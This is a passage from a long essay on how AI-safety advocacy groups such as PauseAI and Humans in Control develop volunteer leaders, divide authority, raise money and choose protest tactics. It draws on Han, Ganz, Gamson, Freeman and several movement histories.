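Han's case studies can't rule out that keen volunteers make organizing possible, rather than organizing making volunteers keen. The low-engagement chapters held few social events partly because they couldn't get enough people to come. A chapter with only three enthusiasts may have to send a newsletter instead of holding a dinner and letting volunteers plan a campaign.

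Han therefore ran a series of field experiments to test part of the explanation. Campaign groups usually send supporters a stream of requests for money or clicks. Han tested messages that treated recipients more like people the group knew, by responding to their goals, mentioning a shared past and future, or inviting them to talk about themselves. Recipients were more likely to sign petitions, recruit others and attend meetings. An AI chapter could do this with little effort by asking a teacher who had mentioned her pupils how the school meeting went, before making any request of her.

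The experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than the case studies, but they tested online appeals, so they don't show that months of coaching turn a petition signer into someone who can run a team. That is the most ambitious part of Han's argument and takes the most resources to put into practice.

Han also studied only twelve chapters, all from two established American associations, and most of the people in her sample were white and middle or upper class. In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (Stepick, Rule and colleagues, 2015), a collection of essays that shares the book's title, the political scientist David Karpf points out that organizing is hard without a large base of supporters. New AI chapters rarely have one. The sociologist Edward Walker adds that money, habits and the examples available to copy limit how freely groups can choose a strategy.

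Han also measured how many people took part and how deeply, not whether their chapters changed policy. A chapter could have many engaged volunteers and still lose every vote, and a lone wolf sometimes gets results. According to a commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, one letter from a PauseAI volunteer in Tasmania led the volunteer's member of parliament to offer a meeting. A group that needs three experts to brief a committee next week should send them. Han's findings matter more to a group that needs hundreds of people to keep showing up.

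### Marshall Ganz's method

Many American groups learned how to organize from Marshall Ganz. He left Harvard in 1964 to join the Freedom Summer project in Mississippi and spent 16 years with the United Farm Workers, the union led by Cesar Chavez. He later returned to Harvard, where he teaches organizing as a set of skills that people can practice.

Developing a volunteer leader starts with a one-to-one meeting, usually of half an hour or more. The organizer explains why she wanted to meet, then asks what the other person cares about and how he came to care about it. She talks about herself too, because people are seldom open with someone who only asks questions. They look for something they both want and something each could contribute. The meeting ends with a specific commitment, such as coming to an event on Thursday and bringing a colleague. An organizer who spends most of the meeting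 explaining how AI systems could escape control learns little about the other person.

Organizers then learn to recruit with a three-part personal story, which Ganz calls public narrative. The "story of self" explains why the speaker got involved, the "story of us" describes what she and her listeners have in common, and the "story of now" explains why they should act together at this moment. Each part centers on a choice somebody faced. A nurse might describe the night her daughter asked whether there was any point in applying to college, and why she went to her first meeting about AI the following week. Her listeners learn what she values from what she did, and they can imagine doing the same. A good story can also make a weak claim persuasive, so AI groups should check the facts in their volunteers' stories as carefully as those in their leaflets.

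The people recruited this way form a team. They need to know who is on it, what they are trying to achieve and how they will make decisions. Each person has a role that the others depend on. If one member finds the venue, another invites people and a third follows up with everyone who came, the others will notice at once when someone doesn't do their part.

Finally, the organizer coaches the team's leader. Suppose only three people came to the leader's first event. The organizer asks what happened, because the right help depends on the cause. If the leader put off phoning people because she was afraid they would say no, she needs encouragement. If she phoned forty people but never clearly asked them to come, she needs to practice asking. If she asked well but invited students during exam week, she needs to rethink her plan. They agree on what she will try next, and the organizer checks later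 whether it worked.

Han's successful groups did much the same, according to a summary by the climate organizer Vanessa Rule in Stepick and colleagues. Their members built relationships, formed teams with deadlines, developed a common story, coached one another and taught newcomers to do the same. This makes Ganz's method a sensible default, though this evidence doesn't show whether a group could do as well without some of the steps, such as the storytelling.

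### The Obama campaigns

Ganz helped design the training for Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign. Paid organizers held one-to-one meetings and gatherings in people's homes to find possible leaders. The organizers tested them with small jobs before asking them to lead a neighborhood team, in which different people took charge of phone calls, door-knocking and data.

By 2012 the Obama campaign had 2.2 million volunteers, including 30,000 leaders in 10,000 neighborhood teams, according to Han, who wrote *Groundbreakers* about it with Elizabeth McKenna. That is three leaders and 220 volunteers per team, so the campaign put most of its coaching into a small fraction of its people and gave everyone else simple, useful tasks. Journalists wrote mostly about its data and technology. Han and McKenna think those tools helped it mobilize, but that it could organize because it had trained so many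 leaders.

AI groups can't expect to reach that scale. Obama was famous, his campaign and its allies spent about $1 billion in 2012, and every volunteer knew the work would end on election day. Knocking on doors is also easier to teach than persuading a legislator's staff that a treaty on superintelligence is realistic.

A movement that wants to last can learn more from what happened to the volunteers. In January 2009 the campaign became Organizing for America, a project of the Democratic National Committee, with an email list of about 13 million addresses. Staff in Washington largely decided what it would work on, above all the health care law that Congress passed in March 2010. Many teams stopped meeting. In a newspaper article in November 2010, just after the Democrats had lost 63 seats in the House of Representatives, Ganz accused Obama of demobilizing the movement that had elected him.

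The campaign was able to rebuild its teams around these leaders for 2012, so their skills hadn't simply disappeared in the four years between. After that election, it became a nonprofit called Organizing for Action, which pushed for gun control and immigration reform but got neither through Congress. It eventually merged into a Democratic redistricting campaign. Most of the volunteers had joined to elect one man, and after he won, they had little say in what the organization did next.

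### A snowflake of 31 people

The snowflake model repeats Ganz's coaching relationship at each level. If one organizer coaches five leaders, and each of them coaches five more, the snowflake has 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 people, and nobody coaches more than five. Joy Cushman, an organizer who contributed to the essays on Han's book, recalls that Ganz found a precedent in the Book of Exodus, where Moses' father-in-law, Jethro, urges him to share leadership before he wears himself out.

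At this size, a snowflake doesn't save any coaching time. If everyone gets half an hour of coaching a week, the 30 people below the organizer need 15 hours in total, whoever provides it, and a full-time organizer could do that herself. The savings come as the group grows. If the 25 outer leaders each coached five people, the snowflake would have 156 members. Coaching all of them directly would take the organizer more than 77 hours a week, but in a snowflake she would still spend only two and a half.

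The smaller snowflake is still worth building, because its five inner leaders learn to coach. Martin describes Australian programs in which paid staff recruit and support volunteers who speak up for people with disabilities. The programs can't expand much, because the volunteers don't learn to recruit and support others. An AI group whose staff coach every volunteer personally would face the same limit.

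A snowflake also loses people. If 10% of the 25 outer leaders leave each month, about 7 will remain after a year (25 × 0.9¹²). If the five inner leaders leave at half that rate, between two and three of them will remain, and fewer than four of the original 25 outer leaders will still be there with the same coach.

By the retention formula for volunteer groups, keeping 25 outer leaders at that rate of loss takes 2.5 new ones a month, or 30 a year. Suppose training takes three months and half of the trainees don't finish. Five people would then have to start every month, and about 15 would be in training at any time. Each inner leader would be coaching three trainees as well as five leaders. A plan that gives every coach exactly five people therefore leaves no room for the trainees needed to replace leaders who leave.

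Replacement is easier when each outer leader has a deputy who already knows the team. A volunteer running a local group can ask somebody to lead every third meeting, so that if she leaves, someone else has already done the job. Her coach can ask about this each time they talk. The coach should also know the deputy, because otherwise an inner leader who leaves takes the only connection to five teams with her.

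### Leadership training in AI groups

Humans in Control is the AI group that follows the snowflake model most openly, and the background of its executive director, Jon Warnow, suits that approach. Besides starting 350.org with others, he was one of the organizers behind the People's Climate March, and he has worked on election campaigns for Congress and the presidency. The group is looking for people who can give time regularly and lead a team or project, particularly students, parents and people in smaller cities or rural areas. For its day of action on November 14, it asked volunteers to host a local event or give a talk on AI risks. These events are a good test of potential leaders, because volunteers have to find a room, invite people and speak in front of them, and a failed event does little harm.

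In a funding application for its student program, Humans in Control planned to start chapters at four campuses, beginning with the University of Virginia, under unpaid student leaders. It asked for at least $25,000, including $10,000 for small grants to chapters and $8,000 for training and in-person gatherings. With $75,000, it would aim for up to ten chapters and spend $25,000 on training and gatherings. This is roughly $6,000 to $7,500 per campus, but the real cost is higher because full-time staff paid from other funds would supervise the students.

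The group plans to count its active volunteers, trained leaders and chapters, and the representatives it contacts and persuades. But "trained leaders" could mean people who only attended a workshop. The number of leaders who have trained someone who now runs a team would better show whether the snowflake model is working.

PauseAI's organizers train the next organizers, an approach the group calls "recursive organising". Da Rui and Fournes trace the idea to Han and to Ella Baker, who trained local leaders in the civil rights movement. At PauseAI's first training conference, in 2025, dozens of volunteers learned about advocacy and AI governance, handed out flyers and held a protest. Some had run a small organization for half a year, while others still felt awkward talking to their families about AI. In the following months, leaders ran their first campaigns and trained newer volunteers, some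 of whom founded national chapters.

One software developer went to PauseAI's second conference, in Brussels in February 2026, where he met people worried about advanced AI in person for the first time. He quit his job and has volunteered full time since March. But people willing to travel to Brussels for an unpopular cause are already unusually committed, so we can learn little from his story about what the training did. PauseAI could learn more by checking, a year after each conference, how many participants are leading something and how many people they have trained.

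PauseAI's German chapter has a more repeatable method. When a possible leader appears in a new city, a full-time volunteer plans the first event with the people there, then travels to the city to help them hand out flyers. The new group joins a monthly call with other local groups, and the national chapter supports it if its leader has to leave. PauseAI needed this because chapters had sometimes closed when one or two key people got busy or moved away. Coaching can also spare volunteers some frustration. An Australian volunteer spent about six hours writing a first email to a politician and called the resulting meeting "woeful". The Australian chapter now shares sample emails and compares the replies.

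PauseAI's written guide for local organizers covers much of what Ganz teaches, including one-to-one meetings, defined roles and a pitch that includes a personal story. But its example of a story is weak. The speaker says he has just started the city's chapter and is here to talk about the risks, which explains what he is doing but not why he chose to do it. The guide also suggests four roles, for media, coalitions, congressional outreach and events, but none is mainly responsible for developing new leaders. Adding a fifth person to do that, even for only two hours a week, would be an easy improvement.

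PauseAI US has advertised for volunteers to run local groups for 5 to 10 hours a week. It welcomes both students with a few months of campus experience and veteran campaigners, and offers a summer internship with regular workshops. For its first national conference, in Washington in April 2026, it planned lobbying workshops followed by meetings with participants' own congressional offices, so that participants would use the training almost immediately.

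Five hours a week isn't much for a local leader. Spending half an hour with each of five volunteers takes half of it, and an evening event can easily use up the rest. The job is manageable in ten hours if someone else handles the press or the mailing list. PauseAI US asks for knowledge of AI governance, which is useful in a meeting with a congressional aide but is little evidence of whether a person can run a team. A longtime school-board member who knows many of the parents in town may be a better choice, since she could learn the policy in a few weeks.

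Coaching is also more emotionally demanding in AI groups. Noah Glusenkamp, whose company made mapping software for campaigns, writes in his essay on Han's book that supporting activists can come close to therapy, and that groups often leave it to young and inexperienced people. A 20-year-old chapter leader may have to comfort someone who expects AI to kill them within a few years. She needs permission to refer that person to professional help, and a coach of her own to call afterwards.

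### What coaching costs when time may be short

Gates (2026), the founder of Humans in Control, writes in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that the chance to slow AI down will probably be brief and that grassroots work takes time. Gates concludes that groups need money within weeks. But someone who takes the short deadline seriously could also conclude that groups don't have time to train leaders.

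Suppose an organizer can bring 20 people to an event each month by phoning them herself. If she instead spends six months training five leaders who can each bring eight people a month, she brings nobody during the training and 40 people a month afterward. After a year, both approaches have produced the same total attendance. But if 10% of the leaders leave each month and she doesn't replace them, training never catches up. After thirteen months, its total is still about 50 attendances lower, and from then on the remaining leaders bring fewer people each month than she could have brought by phone.

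These numbers are invented, but they show when the deadline matters. A group that faces a decisive vote in March should spend the winter mobilizing. A group planning for the 2028 election has time to train leaders, as long as it keeps replacing those who leave. Since nobody knows when AI will become dangerous or when a government might be ready to act, most groups need to do some mobilizing and some training.

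Trained leaders are also useful in a crisis. After a trigger event, 200 newcomers might sign up in a week. An organizer working alone would need most of two weeks to give each one a 20-minute call, and many would have lost interest by then. In a snowflake of 31, the other 30 people could make all the calls over a weekend, at a little over two hours each. Cushman says Han found that some leaders turned to organizing when the public mood suddenly brought them volunteers and money, and others because they had too few resources to do the work alone. AI groups had both reasons to organize in the fall of 2026.

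Programs that develop volunteer leaders may run out of money before they run out of time. Karpf once chaired a Sierra Club committee that paid for organizers at the 20 most promising local sites. The chapters liked the program and it met its goals, but the club closed it after a few years because the few large donors it depended on didn't value the program enough. Donors don't see volunteers learning to run meetings the way they see a march in a photograph. AI groups that rely on a few funders could invite them to sit in on a team meeting led by someone who was new six months earlier.

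A chapter with no staff can start developing leaders without a grant. Its busiest member can ask a newcomer to run the next event with her, and then to run the following one with someone newer.

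## Dividing authority and money between the center and local groups

Volunteers who can run a chapter will also want to make decisions for it. They may want to talk to reporters, pick a local target, invite a union to speak, or spend the money they raised. A movement has to decide which of these they can do without asking, and who steps in when something goes wrong.

### Four ways to divide authority

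Under central control, a national office chooses the campaigns, writes the message and can close a chapter. In a federation, chapters run their own affairs under a charter, and the center keeps a few powers, usually including control of the name. In a distributed campaign, any local group that accepts the shared demand and rules can act under the movement's name without permission. Other groups have no formal structure and make decisions by talking until they agree or the objectors give up.

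| Structure | Speed | Local initiative | Message discipline | Settling disputes | Expelling a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | Fast nationally, slow locally | Low | Strong | Leaders decide | Easy, but can look arbitrary |
| Federation | Fast locally, slower for joint action | High within the charter | Fairly strong | Written procedure, if there is one | Chapter or center decides; center can withdraw the name |
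| Distributed campaign | Very fast | Very high | Depends on people following the rules | Hard, because few people have authority | Center can disown people but hardly stop them |
| No formal structure | Fast among friends, slow in a crowd | High for well-connected people | Weak | Whoever has more influence wins, or people leave | Nobody clearly has the right |

These are tendencies, and a group can mix them. It might let chapters plan their own events but require the center's approval for civil disobedience. That would slow some actions, but a volunteer who wants to hand out flyers on Saturday would not have to wait for a committee.

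### Gamson's 53 groups

William Gamson compared 53 groups that challenged powerful opponents in the United States between 1800 and 1945. He treated acceptance and new advantages as separate outcomes. He called a group bureaucratic if it had a written constitution, a formal list of members and at least three levels of organization. He called it centralized if one leader or committee held most of the power and the branches had little independence.

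Bureaucratic groups were much more likely to gain acceptance, and centralized groups were more likely to win new advantages. Gamson thought that fixed roles and written rules kept a group ready to act, while a strong center helped it contain quarrels. Members split into rival factions in 23 of the groups, and fewer than a quarter of those groups won new advantages, compared with about 70% of the groups that didn't split.

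The sociologist Jack Goldstone reanalyzed Gamson's data in 1980 and disagreed. He set aside the groups that wanted to replace their opponents, which nearly always failed. Among the rest, he found that organization made little difference and that groups tended to win during national crises such as wars and depressions. Gamson defended his results. In 1992 Scott Frey, Thomas Dietz and Linda Kalof analyzed the data again and found that groups without factional splits still did better.

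Even that finding is hard to turn into advice. People quarrel more when they are losing, so failure may cause splits as well as result from them. Likewise, a group that officials already take seriously can more easily afford an office and a membership list. Gamson's groups also had to coordinate without cheap long-distance calls or chat servers. Still, the results give AI groups a reason to decide early how they will handle quarrels, and Goldstone's point about crises suggests that even a well-run group may wait years for its chance.

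### Freeman on hidden leaders

*The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, which began as a 1970 talk by the feminist organizer and political scientist Jo Freeman, is the classic reply to activists who want no leaders. Many women's liberation groups had rejected formal leadership because they associated it with men giving orders. Freeman argued that these groups were led anyway, by friends who talked between meetings. These friends arrived with their minds made up, and nobody could vote them out because they held no official position.

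A newcomer to an unstructured group can't tell how it makes decisions or whom to persuade. Reporters need someone to quote, so they choose a spokeswoman themselves, and other members then resent her. Freeman thought these groups were good at getting women to talk about their lives but bad at carrying out a plan. She proposed that groups delegate specific tasks, make people answer to those who chose them, rotate the jobs, and share information and equipment widely.

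Freeman described what she had seen and did not systematically compare structured and unstructured groups. The anarchist feminist Cathy Levine replied in *The Tyranny of Tyranny* that small groups of friends were a strength, and that big formal organizations wear people out and have elites too. Their disagreement is partly about group size. Six friends who run a reading group on AI don't need bylaws, but a chapter with forty members, $5,000 and a well-known social media account needs them because its informal leaders control things that other people care about.

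An AI chapter can check for hidden leaders by asking its newest members who decides what the group does next. If they name people who hold no formal role, the chapter should either give those people one, with a way to replace them, or make the decisions in a meeting.

### The Clamshell Alliance

The Clamshell Alliance tested leaderless organization on a large scale. Activists in New England founded it in July 1976 to stop construction of a nuclear power plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire. Its members worked in affinity groups, usually of ten to twenty people, who trained together in nonviolence and looked after one another. Each group sent a spokesperson to larger meetings. Decisions needed consensus, so a determined objector could block a proposal.

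On April 30, 1977, about 2,000 people walked onto the construction site. The next day the police arrested 1,414 of them. Many refused to pay bail, and the state held them in National Guard armories for up to two weeks. They kept meeting in their affinity groups, sent spokespeople back and forth and ran workshops. Similar alliances soon formed around the country.

Consensus suited the occupation, since nobody should go to jail because of a vote she lost, but it worked much less well for the next decision. The alliance planned another occupation for June 1978, but the state had put up a fence. Some members, many of them from Boston, wanted to cut it. Others thought this would break the promise of nonviolence and lose the support of people who lived near the plant. Under the consensus rule, either side could block the other.

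Then New Hampshire's attorney general offered to let the alliance hold a legal rally at the site. The coordinating committee accepted without the consent of all the local groups, because there was little time and the Seabrook residents wanted to avoid a confrontation. As many as 20,000 people came, far more than had joined the occupation. But members who had prepared for civil disobedience felt cheated, and some formed a rival group, the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook. It tried to get through the fence in October 1979, but the police drove it back. The original alliance faded. One of the two planned reactors opened in 1990.

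The committee may well have made the right choice, but a few people had made the biggest decision of a movement that claimed to have no leaders, and members had no agreed way to challenge or replace them. Murray Bookchin, an anarchist writer who took part, later complained that a small, close-knit faction had used the consensus process to manipulate everyone else. That is one angry participant's opinion, but Freeman would have predicted what he described.

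The alliance could have kept consensus for affinity groups facing arrest and decided its overall plans by a large majority vote. It could also have named a few people in advance to answer urgent offers. An AI group will need them if a company or minister offers a meeting on two days' notice.

### Extinction Rebellion and Sunrise

Extinction Rebellion, which began in Britain in 2018, tried to write down its rules without creating a command structure, and calls the result a self-organizing system. Volunteers work in small teams called circles. Each circle has a written mandate that states its purpose and what it can decide. Within that mandate, it doesn't need anyone's permission. It should ask the people affected by a decision for advice, but it doesn't have to follow that advice. Anyone who follows the movement's ten principles can also act in its name.

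This let the movement spread very quickly, but it also meant that nobody could reliably stop a bad idea. In October 2019 a few activists planned to disrupt trains in London. Most members who answered an internal poll opposed the plan, but the activists went ahead at Canning Town station during the morning rush, and furious commuters dragged a man off the roof of a train. People blamed the whole movement because the activists had acted in its name.

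The shared name caused trouble in the United States too. Extinction Rebellion's American organization added a demand about racial justice to the three original British ones. Some members objected and set up a separate group, XR America, in 2020, which left two organizations with nearly the same name and different demands.

The Sunrise Movement, which began in the United States in 2017, gave its volunteers similar freedom. Under its principles, any three people could take action as Sunrise, and they should ask one another for advice rather than permission. After a sit-in at Nancy Pelosi's office in November 2018 made the movement famous, young people set up hundreds of local groups, called hubs. National staff raised the money, dealt with politicians and chose the national strategy.

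Sunrise's hubs could act freely locally but had little say in what the movement did nationally. William Lawrence, one of the founders, argued in a 2022 essay, *Understanding Sunrise*, that the movement had never built a democratic way for members to settle its direction. The national staff also had little control over the hubs. In October 2021 the Washington hub pulled out of a voting rights rally because three Jewish organizations that supported Israel were taking part. The national organization criticized the decision, but reporters had already covered it as Sunrise's.

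Sunrise then spent a long time reworking its strategy and structure. In 2023, under a new director, it concentrated on a national campaign for a "Green New Deal for Schools", in which students in different places asked their school boards for the same thing. A shared campaign restores some focus without making the center approve each hub's plans. But it doesn't give members a vote, and a movement that asks people to give years of their time should expect them to want one.

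### PauseAI becomes a federation

PauseAI has moved in the opposite direction from these two groups, toward more formal structure. Its central body is a Dutch foundation set up in February 2024 with charitable tax status, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*. Under the new arrangement, national chapters become separate legal entities that raise their own money. They can do as they like locally, as long as they don't contradict a short set of shared documents: the values, mission, public positions, messaging guidance and a code of conduct that every member signs.

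PauseAI's center licenses the name to each chapter and can revoke the license. It also plans to own the web domains and social media accounts that chapters use. Local groups pass regional press requests to their national chapter, which passes the important ones to PauseAI's communications director. PauseAI now comes close to Gamson's definition of a bureaucratic group because it has a charter, signed-up members and three levels.

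This would have helped at Canning Town, at least afterwards. It also makes a failure at the center more damaging, because whoever controls the foundation would control everyone's accounts. Chapter leaders and senior volunteers can give their views through an advisory council, which PauseAI describes as a source of input. That is less than a vote. A chapter facing the loss of its name should be able to appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision.

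Money will affect this balance as much as the charter does. PauseAI France has more than a hundred paying members, employs its own staff, and started ten local groups in the first half of 2026. If it disagreed with the center, it could probably survive under another name, while a new chapter funded by a small grant from the center could not.

### The break with PauseAI US

The revocable license doesn't cover PauseAI US, whose founder and director, Holly Elmore, raises its money and sets its strategy separately. Outsiders had good reason to be confused about this, since PauseAI's website listed PauseAI US among the national organizations in its network. A reader commenting on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* argued that the two groups would share a reputation whatever their legal status, unless one changed its name.

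When PauseAI appealed for money in mid-2026, another reader complained that it had given the American group a single sentence. PauseAI replied that its relationship with the group wasn't central to an overview of its work and promised to say more. It later emailed its supporters that it "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". A supporter posted the email on the forum LessWrong under the title *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, and a long argument followed there.

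PauseAI said it objected to attacks on people's character, which it called incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence, but it endorsed criticism of harmful actions. It thought researchers who worry about AI were starting to come around to a pause, and that vilifying them would drive them away. PauseAI has also publicly promised, in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, to be respectful, rely on evidence and act in good faith.

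Elmore thinks politeness is part of the problem. One commenter quoted her as saying that it is wrong to work for AI companies, defend them or have friends with a stake in them. "This is not something we can be nice about and discuss over tea," she wrote. *The moral critic of the AI industry*, an interview with her, opens with her response to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's long explanation of why he was joining Anthropic. She called him a "sellout" and his post "grade A cope". According to another commenter's summary of her reasoning, people too easily ignore polite criticism in an emergency, an angry confrontation may start to change someone's mind, and public callouts bring in donations and recruits.

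Elmore had already given up on persuading effective altruists when she wrote *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, before the break. She expected their movement to split into a side that supports the AI industry and a side that opposes it, mostly through advocacy like hers. PauseAI still wanted to persuade effective altruists, so the two groups disagreed about whom to reach as well as about manners.

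PauseAI's decision is easier to defend than the principle it cited. Several people who disliked Elmore's approach still thought it absurd to treat criticism of character as a kind of violence. A campaigner who says a chief executive has broken three promises is telling voters something they need to know about his character. One commenter suggested a more workable rule, under which an organization comments only on what people have done and leaves judgments of character to individuals speaking for themselves. But most people still assume that a founder posting under her own name speaks for her group.

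Nobody has measured whether Elmore's style gains more supporters than it loses. One person on LessWrong hesitated to join PauseAI UK because they assumed that PauseAI endorsed her approach. Others admired her for saying what they were afraid to say, and thought her bluntness made room for more moderate criticism. Both reactions are believable, which is an argument for having two organizations with different names. One commenter proposed that Elmore hand over the PauseAI US name and start a more combative group of her own.

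The two groups could have avoided much of this with a written agreement at the start, when they still got along. It could have covered who owned the name in each country, what each group could say on the other's behalf, and how either could leave. Stop AI, a single small group, has had conflict among its own members. According to Fortune, it says it removed two leading members in 2025.

### How much money the groups have

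PauseAI spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, an average of under $200,000 a year. It now says it needs $300,000 a year just to keep its executive team and hold two training conferences. With about $1 million, it would hire more organizers, a policy director and a fundraiser, so that it is "never again one grant away from closing". With $3.5 million, it would add staff in several countries and increase its support for chapters about tenfold.

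Hiring professionals therefore made PauseAI more capable but also more likely to run out of money. In an older plan, PauseAI reported about €90,000 in the bank, almost no paid staff and more than €40,000 given to volunteers' projects, so it could have gone a long time without a new grant. By mid-2026, with salaries to pay, it had four months of money left, and it is unclear whether it has since found enough to keep its team.

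PauseAI UK costs around £100,000 a year to run. The central foundation paid all of that until the end of June 2026, and earlier that year the chapter had no funding arranged beyond that date. Volunteers can organize a march without paid staff, so the chapter's November march doesn't show that it found new funding.

In a November 2026 survey of the field, Gates concluded that grassroots groups may be the most underfunded part of AI safety, considering how urgent and promising the work is. Gates also thinks that organizers who are always worried about next month's rent stop trying ambitious things, even when they have an opportunity. But Gates founded one of the groups, and most of the groups wrote their own summaries, which nobody checked. The survey is therefore better evidence of what organizers say they need than of what they would achieve with it.

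AI politics is well funded overall. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million, over 160 times what PauseAI spent in three years. By October 2026, funds on the safety side had also become a major force in the midterm elections (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Donors who want to slow AI down evidently have money, but they have mostly put it into elections rather than local organizing.

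### Dues, small gifts and large grants

A group that wants independence from rich donors can charge dues. At £5 a month, PauseAI UK would need about 1,670 paying members to cover £100,000 a year. If all of its roughly 100 reliable participants paid, they would raise £6,000 a year. Dues can't support a staff until a movement is much larger than this one. They are still worth collecting, because people who pay tend to expect a say, and leaders who depend on their money have to listen. A group should let people who can't afford dues join without paying.

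Small donations bring in money from people who would never come to a meeting, but they arrive unevenly, and fundraisers soon learn that frightening emails raise money. At Christmas 2025, PauseAI's supporters put up €21,000 to match other people's donations, according to the group's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*. If other donors matched all of it, the total would cover about two months of PauseAI's present survival budget.

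A group can fund a year of work with one successful application for a large grant, but it can lose that funding if its next application is rejected, and the person who decides isn't a member. Humans in Control sensibly asks for small recurring gifts to broaden its base and large multi-year commitments to pay its staff. Pull the Plug also combines memberships, foundations and individual donors.

American groups also have to consider tax law. Humans in Control is split into a charity that trains volunteers and educates the public, and a second legal entity that can do the work with candidates that a charity can't legally fund. Large foundations usually find it easier to give to the charity, so a group can have plenty of money for workshops but too little for the election work it trained volunteers to do.

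### Whether donors tame movements

Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued in *Poor People's Movements* (1977) that poor people win concessions through disruption, and that organizers waste the opportunity for it by building formal organizations, which then depend on elites for support. If they are right, a large grant could harm a protest group even when the donor means well.

Studies of the American civil rights movement partly support them. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert found in 1986 that foundations increased their giving after protest had grown, and gave mostly to moderate, professional organizations. The money pulled the movement toward professional work, but Jenkins and Eckert didn't think it caused the movement's decline. The organizations it funded also helped put legal victories into practice.

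In the 1920s the NAACP, the leading Black civil rights organization, was campaigning mainly against lynching and mob violence. The political scientist Megan Ming Francis argued in 2019 that a wealthy foundation, the Garland Fund, used its grants to steer the NAACP toward fighting school segregation. The fund didn't have to make threats, because the NAACP needed money and the fund preferred education. The legal campaign eventually led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, one of the great victories of the century, but Black Americans in the 1920s might still have chosen to put protection from murder first.

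Something similar may have happened in AI safety. A commenter on the PauseAI dispute claimed that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major donor in the field, had refused to fund advocacy or anything resembling a call for violence, which it defined broadly enough to include jokes. The commenter suspected that this made PauseAI anxious about offending donors and their allies. PauseAI gave its own reasons for the break, which are consistent with how it has presented itself to the public. Even so, a group in its position can hardly tell how much of its caution is strategic rather than a result of needing the next grant.

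Leaders can make this easier to judge by writing down their demand and their limits before they apply for money. If they later change the demand, members can ask why.

### The charge that donors manufacture the protests

Opponents make the stronger claim that the protests aren't real. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026) puts "protests" in quotation marks when describing a march on OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco. Matching T-shirts are weak evidence for this claim, since a chapter can buy them for a few hundred dollars.

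There is better evidence that rich donors matter. The Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest single funder, as Fortune reported. The institute owes most of its wealth to a 2021 cryptocurrency gift from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. A decision by one institute can determine whether PauseAI's staff get paid. This doesn't show that the institute created the volunteers' worries. Most of PauseAI's volunteers work for nothing, and anyone trying to manufacture a mass movement would presumably have spent more than $200,000 a year.

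A group can answer the charge by publishing who its large donors are, what share of its budget they provide, and how many unpaid volunteers it has. This will lead to some unfriendly articles, but the coverage would be worse if a reporter found the donors first.

### Gifts from people at AI companies

Many of the people who worry most about AI and can afford to donate work at the companies building it. Humans in Control accepts gifts from these companies' employees but not from their founders or top executives, presumably because executives set company policy and most employees don't. Employees may also be useful allies, since they could provide information or refuse to work on a dangerous system.

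The rule as Humans in Control summarizes it depends on a donor's job title rather than the amount given, but an early employee with valuable shares can give far more than many executives could. If staff at one company gave a group a third of its income, the group's leaders might start to find that company's competitors more alarming. Its volunteers might also struggle to explain the money to a union member who already suspects that AI companies are promoting the panic. A group that shares Elmore's view of people who work in the industry couldn't take such gifts without looking hypocritical.

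Refusing them wouldn't remove the connection. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen asks how badly a crash in AI companies' value would hurt the whole field's funding. Chen suspects that, like employees and the OpenAI Foundation, two of the field's biggest individual donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, have much of their wealth tied up in AI. A successful pause would probably lower the value of the shares that pay for campaigns like PauseAI's. One reply was that this might not matter, because money would be less urgent once AI slowed down. But governments would have to enforce a pause for years, and the volunteers monitoring them would still need money for rooms, training and a few salaries.

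A group could deal with most of the problem by capping the share of its budget that comes from employees of any one AI company at, say, 10%, publishing the total each year and returning anything above the cap. It should set the cap before it receives its first large donation, since few treasurers will want to argue for one afterwards.

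## Choosing protest tactics and staying nonviolent

Many people first learn of a volunteer group from a news photograph of a protest. Before it protests, the group has to decide whom it wants to persuade, how much disruption to cause, and what it will do if someone on its own side wants to hurt people.

### What politicians notice

The sociologist Charles Tilly thought protesters try to show that they are worthy of respect, united, numerous and committed. In *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave tested this idea on 269 Belgian politicians. Each politician watched a television news report about a demonstration. Versions of the report differed in how the demonstrators behaved, whether they agreed with one another, how many came and how determined they seemed. The politicians then said how much the issue mattered, where they stood on it and what they intended to do.

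The protesters' numbers and unity influenced politicians the most. Politicians' existing views also mattered a lot, but the researchers found no sign that the protest moved only those who already sympathized. The experiment's main weakness is that it recorded politicians' intentions just after they watched the film, before any lobbyist or party whip had argued the other side.

Unity is usually easier to improve than numbers. A chapter can't turn 300 marchers into 3,000 by next month, but it can print one demand on most of the placards. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) describes posters at anti-AI protests that show everything from killer robots to the water chatbots use, and says it is often unclear which technology the protesters oppose. It also argues that treating AI as one all-powerful force helps the companies by making their products look more impressive.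 That second claim is hard to reconcile with the money the industry spends on fighting regulation. But the criticism of the posters is fair, because a legislator who sees ten demands can pick the easiest one or ignore them all.

The two big London marches of late 2026 differed in the range of issues they raised. The placards that Anadolu Ajansı noted at PauseAI's November march were all about danger and regulation. For the December march, Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI* listed misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright, strained public services and damage to the environment. A broader list gives more people a reason to come, but it makes the crowd's demand harder for journalists to sum up in a sentence.

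### Effects on votes and opinions

Large protests happen where people already care, so comparing places with large and small protests is misleading. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Andreas Madestam and colleagues used the weather to get around this problem. On April 15, 2009, the conservative Tea Party movement held rallies against taxes and government spending in more than 500 American towns and cities, and rain kept people away in some of them. The researchers compared rainy counties with dry ones that had been about equally likely to get rain that day, so chance determined which counties got rain.

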